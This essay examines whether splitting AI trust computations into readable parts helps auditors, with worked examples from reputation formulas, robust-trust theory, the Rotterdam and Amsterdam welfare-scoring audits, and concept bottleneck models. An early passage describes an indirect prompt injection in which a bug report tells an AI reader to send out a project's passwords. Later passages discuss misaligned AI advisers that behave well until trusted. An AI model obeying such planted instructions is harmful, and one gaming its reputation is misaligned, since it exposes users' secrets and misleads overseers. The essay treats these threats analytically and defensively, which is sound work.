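# Transparency of trust computations in AI systems: whether readable parts make safety easier to audit

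## What a trust computation is, and the case for splitting it into parts

AI systems constantly have to decide how far to rely on people, documents, instructions and other programs that they cannot fully check. The part of a system that sets this degree of reliance is called a trust computation. The party that relies on another is the trustor, and the party it relies on is the trustee. In some systems a programmer can print the trust computation as a formula, while in others it is embedded in a neural network and can be observed only through the network's behavior. Auditors check in a structured way whether an AI system behaves acceptably and, when it does not, why it fails. They want to know where the degree of reliance comes from because too much or too little can do harm. One proposal for helping them is to split the computation into components, which are named parts that an auditor can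 inspect and test separately.

Suppose a bank asks a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, how much to lend to a small business owner. The bank doesn't ask for a trust score, but the sum the model gives corresponds to some level of implicit trust in the applicant, as Lerman and Dover observe in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (2025).

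Or suppose a research assistant built on such a model finds two web pages that disagree about the safe dose of a drug. One is from a hospital pharmacy, and the other is from a shop that sells the drug. Whatever dose the assistant reports, it has weighed one source against the other.

In the last, less obvious case, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software for a user) opens a bug report to fix the bug. One line in the report tells any AI system reading it to send the project's passwords to an outside address. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a database record. The agent should believe what the report says about the bug but not follow its instructions, so the same text calls for two kinds of trust. Models do confuse the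 two. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests this may be because, in training, the top search results or a script's output are usually more authoritative about the facts than the user is, even though the model is not supposed to trust them.

In all of these cases a machine places trust in others. Most research on trust and AI concerns the trust that people place in machines. The two are separate, so a loan officer may have full confidence in a model that gives applicants of one religion far too little credit. Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, in *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, use the term "artificial trust" for an agent's belief about a human's trustworthiness. Lerman and Dover prefer "emulated trust", which avoids suggesting that the model has an attitude towards the applicant. Whether it has one makes no difference to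 an audit, which can check the size of the loan either way.

### Trust and its components

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used account of what makes a trustee worth relying on. It defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on this even without being able to monitor or control that party. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. An employee whose boss always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict the boss's reaction and will still keep quiet. Trust also differs from the risky act that may follow it. In this model, the act depends on both the level of trust and the perceived risk, so the amount someone lends is an imperfect measure of their trust in the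 borrower.

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of earlier proposals to three properties of the trustee. Competence, which they call ability, is skill within a specific domain, so a firm may trust an engineer to do the analysis but not to phone an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable, so a person who consistently pursues profit at all costs lacks integrity unless the trustor accepts that principle. They also add a property of the trustor, the propensity to trust, which determines how much the trustor trusts a complete stranger.

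They hold that the three properties are related but can vary independently, and give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. An able and honest manager who has no attachment to the employee may pass on a confessed mistake to the company. A kind manager who lacks ability may seriously damage the employee's career. A lack of any one property can therefore undermine trust. Most people would apply the same reasoning to the shop's web page about the drug, since the shop may know the right dose but has something to gain by misstating it. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) gives a related account for artificial agents, based mainly on the trustor's beliefs that the trustee can do what the trustor needs (competence) and will do it (willingness).

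### What it means to understand a model

Naming the components of trust does not make them readable in a working system. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will arrive at a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

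A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats these as nested levels, so any simulatable model is also decomposable. But a decomposable model can be too large to simulate, as with a trust formula of five thousand weighted terms, which nobody could run in their head. Lipton remarks that a very large linear model or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. There is no standard way to measure either property. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured simulatability by asking people for a formula's output, and decomposability by asking them how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval.

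The case for splitting up a trust computation is a case for decomposability, about which Lipton gave two warnings. First, the inputs must themselves be readable. An auditor learns very little from a weight of 6,000 on "integrity" if the integrity score comes from another network that nobody understands. Second, a weight's meaning can depend on which other inputs the model has. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

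### Why parts might help an auditor

Suppose the bank's model offers far too little to an able and honest applicant. An auditor who sees only the final figure would find it hard to tell even that something is wrong, because no record states what the correct loan would have been. The component scores are easier to check, because the auditor can compare the competence score with the applicant's history of running businesses and the integrity score with the contracts the applicant kept or broke. If the competence score is right and the integrity score is far off, the auditor has narrowed the search to one part, which the bank can repair without changing the others.

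Castelfranchi and Falcone made a similar point against treating trust as a single probability. Two delegations may have the same chance of success, one because the task is nearly impossible for anybody and the other because the person is unreliable. An impossible task calls for changing the circumstances, while an unreliable person needs motivation, training or replacement. The probability alone isn't enough to choose between these remedies. Separating the parts also helps with the coding agent that reads a poisoned bug report. If belief in a text's facts and obedience to its orders are separate, an engineer can set obedience to zero without making the agent doubt every bug report it reads.

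Readable parts can also expose an input that should not be there, or one that affects the result in the wrong way. Lipton recounts a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. Testing the model's accuracy on similar data would therefore not have revealed the problem, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive. A doctor who can see asthma as a separate term that lowers the predicted risk can object to it at once.

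### Rudin's argument, and the objection about accuracy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that designers who want these benefits should build models that people can interpret from the start, rather than keep an opaque model and fit a second, simpler one to explain it. An explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere would make that model unnecessary. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a reader cannot tell where. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%.

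A model can match a system's outputs without computing them the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and quite possibly does not use race except through its correlation with those other factors. ProPublica's model may therefore have tracked the scores well but described a different computation. She adds that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence. Many judges may not know this, but they would see it immediately if they could read the model.

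Rudin finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data come as a table with meaningful columns. She calls it a myth that transparency generally requires giving up accuracy, which is the usual objection to having banks and courts use readable models. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. In a 2018 contest using data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. By her account, interpretable models did just as well, and one won a prize. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting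 the data.

She also has a theoretical reason to expect this. A finite dataset usually permits a great many models with nearly the same accuracy (a "Rashomon set"), and the larger that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin presents this as a suspicion, supported by how often very different algorithms perform about equally well. She concedes that finding the simple model can require difficult computation and experts in the field.

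Other comparisons support her in part. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They mostly compared these methods with one another, so they did not measure the gap to black boxes, but they found that methods that explicitly search for the sparsest model take much longer to train. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be readable beat ordinary interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and came close to the black boxes. This result counts against the claim that simple models lose no accuracy, but gives some support to the claim that readable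 models need not lose any.

Rudin's reply looks strong for a loan decision on tabular data, but it applies less broadly than her title suggests. Her evidence comes from tables and some image classification, and none of the comparisons involves a system that reads free text and must judge whether a line in a bug report is information or an order.

### An invented loan, and four conditions

A small example, invented for the purpose, shows what an auditor could gain from parts and what has to be true first. A lender scores each applicant from 0 to 1 on the three components and computes

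loan = 10,000 + 8,000 × competence + 1,000 × benevolence + 6,000 × integrity

The constant of 10,000 roughly corresponds to propensity, because it is what an applicant who scores zero on everything gets. Suppose two applicants both score 1 on all three components, but the lender offers one 25,000 and the other 30,000. The named parts add up to 10,000 + 8,000 + 1,000 + 6,000 = 25,000, so something outside the formula added 5,000 to the larger offer.

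The gap might come from the applicant's age or sex; Lerman and Dover found effects of both in some language models' loan decisions. It might also be chance, since language models often pick their words with some randomness, so the auditor should rerun both applications many times before accusing anyone. If the gap remains, the auditor should then change one detail of the application at a time until it closes. The two matching applicants would have aroused suspicion even without a formula, but the formula lets the auditor check any single offer against the sum of its parts, without needing a matching pair.

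Inferring a hidden input from a leftover 5,000 can fail in several ways, and each implies a condition the parts must meet.

The parts must be **complete**, meaning they account for the whole output. If the lender also legitimately adjusts offers for collateral and the formula omits this, nearly every applicant will show a leftover amount, and an auditor can't conclude anything from the 5,000. Completeness is the easiest condition to check because it only requires arithmetic over many cases.

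The parts must be **faithful**, meaning that the formula matches what the system uses. If an analyst fitted the formula afterwards to a sample of past offers, the 5,000 might be the analyst's error. A fitted formula could even reproduce every past offer while the system used something else that correlated with competence, which is Rudin's criticism of ProPublica's model. The auditor cannot detect this by adding up the parts and has to intervene, for instance by lowering the competence score from 1 to 0.5 inside the system and checking whether the offer drops by 4,000.

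The parts must be **separable**, meaning that each reflects only what its name covers. (Mayer and colleagues use the same word to mean that a trustee's properties can vary independently, but that is a claim about people and guarantees nothing about a program's scores.) Suppose the lender's system gives a younger applicant 0.5 for competence and an older one with an identical business record 1. The younger applicant receives 21,000, the parts add up to exactly 21,000, and the formula is what the system computes. Yet the competence score now includes the effect of age. This is called leakage, and neither a search for leftover amounts nor the test on the competence score would catch it. To find it, the auditor has to keep the business record fixed, vary the age, and check whether the competence score changes.

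Finally, the parts must be **usable**, which means auditors can use them to find faults they would otherwise miss. A formula of three thousand terms could satisfy every other condition without helping an auditor. Rudin cites the finding from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, which favours short formulas. But a short formula may also lead readers to check only the sum. Only experiments on auditors can show whether seeing the parts helps them catch more faults.

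## Trust scores with a readable formula

The invented lender's formula could not produce a loan until someone supplied a competence score and an integrity score. Reputation systems calculate trust from past dealings instead. Each party counts how many of its dealings with another went well or badly, and a short formula turns those counts into a degree of trust. Online marketplaces made the idea familiar. In the early 2000s, eBay scored sellers by adding up the +1, 0 and −1 ratings buyers gave them over the previous six months. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, describes the aim as letting people judge how reliable a party is before they depend on it. Programs that buy things or share files can use the same arithmetic.

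### Counting good and bad experiences

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed one of the simplest formulas. If a trustor has had r good experiences with a trustee and s bad ones, then

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula comes from probability theory. It assumes that the trustee has a fixed but unknown chance of behaving well, and that at first every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After r successes and s failures, the possible values follow a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. In effect, the trustor begins with one imaginary good experience and one imaginary bad one, so a stranger scores 0.5. This starting value corresponds to the propensity to trust in Mayer and colleagues' model, and an auditor can see it and object to it.

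The score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Subjective logic, a method Jøsang developed for reasoning from incomplete evidence, accounts for this by dividing the trustor's opinion into belief, r/(r + s + 2); disbelief, s/(r + s + 2); and uncertainty, 2/(r + s + 2). The three add up to 1, and the score equals the belief plus half the uncertainty.

An agent with 8 good experiences and 2 bad ones on its record scores 9/12 = 0.75, with an uncertainty of 2/12, or about 0.17. An agent with 80 good and 20 bad has the same proportion of good experiences, and scores 81/102, or about 0.79, with an uncertainty of 0.02. One more bad experience would lower the first score to 0.69 but leave the second at about 0.79. If the system deals only with agents above 0.7, that one experience would exclude the first agent, and an auditor could not tell this from the scores alone.

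The same method covers referrals. Suppose agent A has never dealt with C, but B has and shares its opinion. A multiplies B's belief and disbelief about C by its own belief in B, and treats the rest as uncertainty. If A has found 8 of B's referrals good and 2 bad, its belief in B is 8/12, or 0.67. If B has had 80 good and 20 bad experiences with C, B's belief in C is 0.78 and its disbelief 0.20. A ends up with a belief of 0.52, a disbelief of 0.13 and an uncertainty of 0.35, which gives a score of 0.70. Nearly all of the 0.35 comes from A's doubts about B, which the auditor can see by looking at the two opinions separately. A must have a record of B's referrals for this calculation. If A used its record of buying from B instead, it would be assuming that an honest seller is also a good judge of other sellers.

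In a large network, most agents have never met, so they have to rely on long chains of referrals. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, combines these referrals by repeated averaging. Each member subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other member, sets negative results to zero, and divides by the total so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. It then asks the members it trusts whom they trust, and weights their answers by its own trust in them. As it repeats this with their contacts, and then with the contacts of those contacts, the answers settle on one list of scores for the whole network. This list is the principal eigenvector of the table of individual trust values, hence the name. In every round, the algorithm also reassigns a fixed fraction of the trust to a few members whom the designers chose in advance,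 so that a group whose members trust only one another cannot collect it all.

Someone who holds the whole table can repeat each step of EigenTrust, so it is decomposable in Lipton's sense. It is hardly simulatable, because each member's score depends on everybody's ratings. Dividing by the total also discards the amount of evidence behind a rating, which subjective logic keeps. A member whose only good download came from one partner gives that partner all its trust, just as it would after a thousand good downloads from that partner alone.

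### What the counts leave out

An auditor with the log of experiences can recompute any beta score and find out which events changed it. The formula is, by construction, a complete and faithful account of how the score is calculated. But the auditor can't learn from it whether the recorded experiences happened.

If the agent with 8 good and 2 bad experiences arranges 30 fake good ratings, its score rises from 0.75 to 39/42, or 0.93, and its uncertainty falls from 0.17 to 0.05. The system becomes more confident in a less accurate score. Two agents can get a similar result by praising each other after every trivial exchange. A system could discard ratings that differ sharply from the majority, but this works badly if most of the raters are colluding.

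Bad agents can also start again under a new name. An agent with 2 good and 8 bad experiences scores 3/12 = 0.25, while a newcomer scores 0.5, so any agent below 0.5 can raise its score by changing its name. The designers could lower the starting score, but that would also penalize honest newcomers. They could also verify identities or make them harder to obtain, but the auditor would then have to inspect those safeguards as well as the formula.

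Finally, "good" and "bad" combine properties that Mayer and colleagues separated. A disorganised seller who fails to deliver 20 orders in 100 has the same score as one who delivers the 80 cheapest orders and steals the payment for the 20 most expensive, although the first lacks competence and the second lacks integrity. A buyer about to place a large order would want to know which seller it was dealing with, but the counts do not distinguish them.

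### Limiting what an adviser can change

The dishonest seller exploits the assumption that the future will resemble the record. A trustor can drop this assumption and ask how much harm a hostile adviser could do. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) derive the best rule for acting on a report from an adviser who may be misaligned. The adviser is aligned with a known probability α, in which case it reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it may report anything. The decision-maker chooses the rule with the highest expected payoff, assuming that a misaligned adviser makes whatever report harms them most.

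The paper proves that every optimal rule amounts to a "trust region". The decision-maker takes reports inside the region at face value and combines them with its own information in the usual way. It replaces any report outside the region with the closest belief on the boundary, where closeness depends on the loss a mistake would cause. The rule limits the influence of extreme reports because reacting strongly to them would give a misaligned adviser its best chance to cause a large loss.

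Their main example is a doctor who decides whether to order more tests, using her own examination and an AI system's reading of an X-ray. When the two kinds of correct decision are equally valuable, and her signal and the system's are equally informative, the region is an interval around 0.5 with the lower end at

(√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)) / 2α

For α = 0.75, the interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. If the system reports a 99% chance of illness, the doctor treats it as 64% and orders tests only if her own evidence alone puts the chance at 36% or more. If she took the 99% at face value, she would order tests even if her own evidence put the chance at only 1%. Even at α = 0.99, the interval runs only from about 0.08 to 0.92, so a report from an adviser who is almost certainly honest still cannot decide alone whether she orders tests.

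When the question has only two possible answers and α is one half or less, the best rule is to ignore the adviser. With more possible answers the threshold can be much lower, in some cases 1/N for N answers. The interval also disappears if the decision-maker has only two actions and no information of its own. It should then generally trust every report or none. It should trust them all when α exceeds the larger of L and G, divided by L + G, where G is the expected gain from the second action in the cases that favour it and L is the expected loss in the others. If L is three times G, α has to exceed 0.75. Clipping therefore cannot help a coding agent that must either run or refuse a command and has no evidence of its own.

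Dworczak and Smolin write mainly about people who use AI advice, but their mathematics doesn't require the trustor to be a person. They suggest placing such a rule as a readable layer between the modules of a larger AI system, where it would stop an error in one module from causing an extreme action in the next. An auditor could then check two numbers and test whether any input gets past them. α, which the model takes as given, is harder to check. A beta score of 0.75 is an unreliable estimate of α because a misaligned adviser can behave well until it reaches that score.

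*The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides whether to delegate tasks to an AI agent that has separate reputations for ability and honesty. When the agent's reputation for ability is very high and its reputation for honesty is less than perfect, there is an equilibrium in which the user always delegates, even when the agent reports low confidence. This is a theoretical result about strategic players, and real agents may behave differently, but it is a reason to worry about high reputations and to show auditors the two reputations separately.

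### Learning the curves from data

A bank or a welfare office knows far more about an applicant than a count of past dealings, and has old cases to learn from. An additive model uses both and keeps the form of a sum:

output = constant + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + …

Each f is a curve that the training procedure fits to the data. The invented loan formula was the special case in which all the curves are straight lines. A person's score is the sum of the curves' values at that person's inputs. If the output has to be a probability, a fixed S-shaped function then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Designers can also add terms for pairs of inputs, each of which fits on a page as a coloured map. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees, most of which use only one input.

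The pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, was of this kind. Researchers on an earlier project on the same disease had found the asthma pattern in a set of learned rules, which helped persuade them not to use a more accurate neural network on patients. They could correct the one pattern they had seen, but had no way to find others like it in the network. In the additive model, each such pattern has its own curve. Its curves showed that chronic heart disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, presumably because doctors treated those patients sooner.

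A doctor can correct the model directly by setting the asthma term to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because the algorithm might then learn the same pattern from something that accompanies asthma, such as an inhaler prescription.

But the curves also depend on the algorithm used to fit them. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on the same datasets and found that models of similar accuracy could have quite different curves. Some models relied on only a few inputs and could miss patterns that mattered to small groups of people. Curves can differ when inputs are correlated. For example, if nearly all the older applicants in a bank's data have also been in business longer, one algorithm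 may produce a model that relies on age and another a model that relies on experience, and both will predict repayment equally well. An auditor will object to age discrimination only if given the first model.

Because many models can be equally accurate, Rudin expected at least one of them to be simple. Having many such models also limits what an auditor can learn from a curve. The curve for age correctly shows how this model uses age, but it is weak evidence of how age affects repayment, and the curve for experience may include some of age's effect.

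### Rotterdam's welfare score

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined models that the Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam built to score people on welfare. The scores count as trust computations here because they determine how much a city relies on what people have told it about their lives. Only Amsterdam's model had a readable formula, so Rotterdam's is a useful comparison.

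From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used its model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the welfare rules. The city selected those with the highest scores for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average. Officials could check their bank statements or visit them. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and combined 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. Anyone can follow a single tree, but the full model has up to 4,500 questions, too many for a person to keep in mind while working out how gender affects the score.

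Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the list of inputs and the model file. The city refused to release the training data, then disclosed it by accident in the source code of some charts. With all of this, the journalists could run the model as often as they liked. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. Then they ran the test proposed for the invented lender, making two copies of the data, giving everybody in one copy a characteristic that nobody in the other had, and scoring both.

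The two comparisons often produced different results. Parents appeared among the top tenth of scores about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. When the journalists changed only the number of children, from none to one, the corresponding factor was 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics that parents share. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone produced a difference of almost 0.02, because other characteristics partly offset it. Age mattered most. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the young scoring highest.

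Testing inputs one at a time can understate their combined effect, as the roughly 20 inputs related to language showed. When the journalists changed only the result of the Dutch language requirement, people marked as failing it were more than 1.5 times as likely to reach the high-risk group as people marked as having passed it 720 days earlier. When they changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, the factor was 2.22. Another input recorded the language a person spoke. Many people had the code 0 for this input, and they appeared unusually often in the high-risk group, but the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant. When the journalists changed everyone's data to describe a migrant mother, the model was more than five times as likely to flag them as when the data described a single Dutch man.

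van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified such biases before it used the model, by examining the input categories and their history in the Dutch welfare system. This seems right about the presence of gender and language among the inputs, which anyone could read off the list. The list could not have told the city how large the effects were, or that the gender effect was partly hidden. For that someone had to run the model.

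Rotterdam withheld the labels recording who had broken the rules, so nobody outside the city could tell how often the scores were wrong for each group. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. About half the people in the training data had a record of some violation, compared with around 21% in a random sample. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative set of that size would have had about 880, so the model had learned how to use age, its most important input, from very few young people.

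Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before withdrawing the model in 2021, and came to regard the language inputs as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. Its code had contained a script to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

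### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to an investigator. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, less bias, and better results than its caseworkers achieved. Lighthouse Reports found the city forthcoming from the start. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over some data, so it ran the journalists' tests on that data itself.

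The model's design was very easy for an auditor to read. It was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs describing applicants' behaviour and characteristics. The inputs excluded gender, ethnic background and other characteristics protected by discrimination law. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city promised that it would be clear which data had led to a flag.

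The designers knew that harmless-looking inputs might stand in for nationality, so they tested the results by group. They had to choose a definition of fairness for this, and the choice mattered. The figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model were as follows.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
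| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. No adjustment could have removed all four gaps. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled "investigation worthy". If the model had flagged the same share of both groups, and the same share of those flags had been wrong, it would have wrongly flagged the same share of each group. But a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate, so those applicants would still have faced a higher risk of a false flag. The labels came from past investigations and, the city admitted, involved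 subjective judgement, so the difference between 47% and 60% might partly reflect how caseworkers had treated people before.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that needless investigations would fall evenly on the groups. It tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The caseworkers it was meant to improve on had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants, if anything, less often than Dutch ones.

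The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. This weakened the link between a non-Western background and being worth investigating in the data used to retrain the model. After retraining, the gap in false flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But the gap in the last measure in the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which nobody had tried to correct.

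The city then piloted the new model on all incoming applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the register. The bias was now reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model mostly led to more investigations, and an investigation was about as likely to find something as under the old procedure. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

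The training data plausibly explain one fault. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of recipients in ordinary practice. The threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for real applications, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias remains unexplained.

The readable form gave the city's model two real advantages over Rotterdam's. The input list showed that the model made no direct use of nationality or gender, and a caseworker could see which inputs had pushed an application over the threshold. But in the investigators' account, nobody found any of the faults by reading a curve. The city found the first bias, and later its reversal in the pilot, by comparing flags with the results of reinvestigation for each group. A curve could not have shown either, because nationality was not an input and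 so had no curve. Any influence it had passed through the 15 inputs the model did use, which is leakage in the sense defined earlier. The city repaired the model by changing the data and letting the algorithm draw new curves, rather than editing a curve as a doctor could with the asthma term.

In the Rotterdam audit, the journalists could open an opaque model and change its inputs at will. They learned a great deal about what drove the score but almost nothing about its mistakes. In the Amsterdam audit, they had error counts for eight demographic groupings and could track how the errors changed. However, they depended on the city to run the tests, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

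### What a scored person can demand in the EU

Both investigations depended on cities that chose to cooperate. A person who only wants to know why an automated system rated her as untrustworthy has a narrower right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what that right includes.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet answered that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and a second court, which had to enforce the ruling, appointed an expert to say what a proper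 answer would contain. The expert's list resembles a readable formula. It included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the woman received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

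The EU court instead requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work this out by rerunning its model with one input altered, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, so the right to an explanation does not require an additive model. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that sounds reasonable but describes some other computation.

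The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the court had already held in 2023 that a credit agency's score counts as such a decision if whoever makes the final decision relies on it heavily. It is less clear that a welfare flag would count when its only immediate effect is to send a file to a human investigator. An applicant who learns how her own data affected her score would also still need other people's results to find out whether people of her nationality receive twice as many false flags.

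Companies often reply that their formula is a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the court held that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

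## Learned models with named intermediate steps

The models in the previous section start from inputs that already have names, such as an applicant's age or the number of good dealings. Loan applications written as letters don't come divided into named inputs, and bug reports don't either. A neural network can read both, but the numbers it computes on the way to a decision have no names. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea for including named numbers among these steps. One network scores the input on a fixed list of concepts that people have chosen, and a second network computes the decision from those scores alone. An auditor can read each score, overwrite one that looks wrong, and see the resulting decision.

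### Training, prediction and correction

Suppose the invented lender now accepts letters. To train the model, loan officers read a few thousand old letters and score each one for competence, benevolence and integrity. They also record the sum the bank should have lent. The first part of the model, a network, learns to predict the three scores from the letter. The second part learns to predict the sum from the scores. Suppose it learns the lender's earlier formula.

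A new letter arrives, and the first network gives it 0.62 for competence, 0.5 for benevolence and 0.3 for integrity. The offer is 10,000 + 8,000 × 0.62 + 1,000 × 0.5 + 6,000 × 0.3 = 17,260. A loan officer reads the letter and finds that it mentions a lawsuit over unpaid bills owed to the applicant. She raises the integrity score to 0.9, and the offer rises to 20,860.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the officers' own scores. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's scores, including any mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise the error in the decision plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, the first part can distort the concepts when that improves the decision.

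The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. The model graded knee X-rays for arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. With joint training, its typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the jointly trained model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Replacing the model's predictions for just two concepts with their true values reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers took these corrections from the dataset's labels, not from people working with the model.

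In one case, with λ set to 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the model's scores with the true values slightly increased its error. The second part had apparently come to depend on something in the scores that the true values did not contain.

### How a score of 0.62 leaks

Suppose one of the lender's concepts is whether an applicant has run a business before, and the score is the network's estimated probability that they have. Among applicants who have run one, the network gives 0.62 to those under 30 and 0.64 to the rest. Both scores round to yes, so an auditor who checks the rounded answers against the applicants' histories finds no mistake.

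If a formula adds 8,000 to the loan per point, the difference of 0.02 changes the loan by only 160. But if the second part is a neural network, it can learn to set the loan at 20,000 for scores below 0.63 and 25,000 for scores above it. The loan then depends on age, even though age is not on the list of concepts. If the auditor corrects both scores to 1, the difference between the applicants disappears, but few training scores were exactly 1, so the network may produce a poor offer for both.

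Joint training encourages concept scores to carry extra information, because the first network is rewarded for anything that improves the decision. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this also happens without joint training. The researchers took images of handwritten digits, left out every 4 and 5, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so the correct labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores did so correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first network had not been trained on the odd-or-even task. Its scores differed between digits because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept, and a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does.

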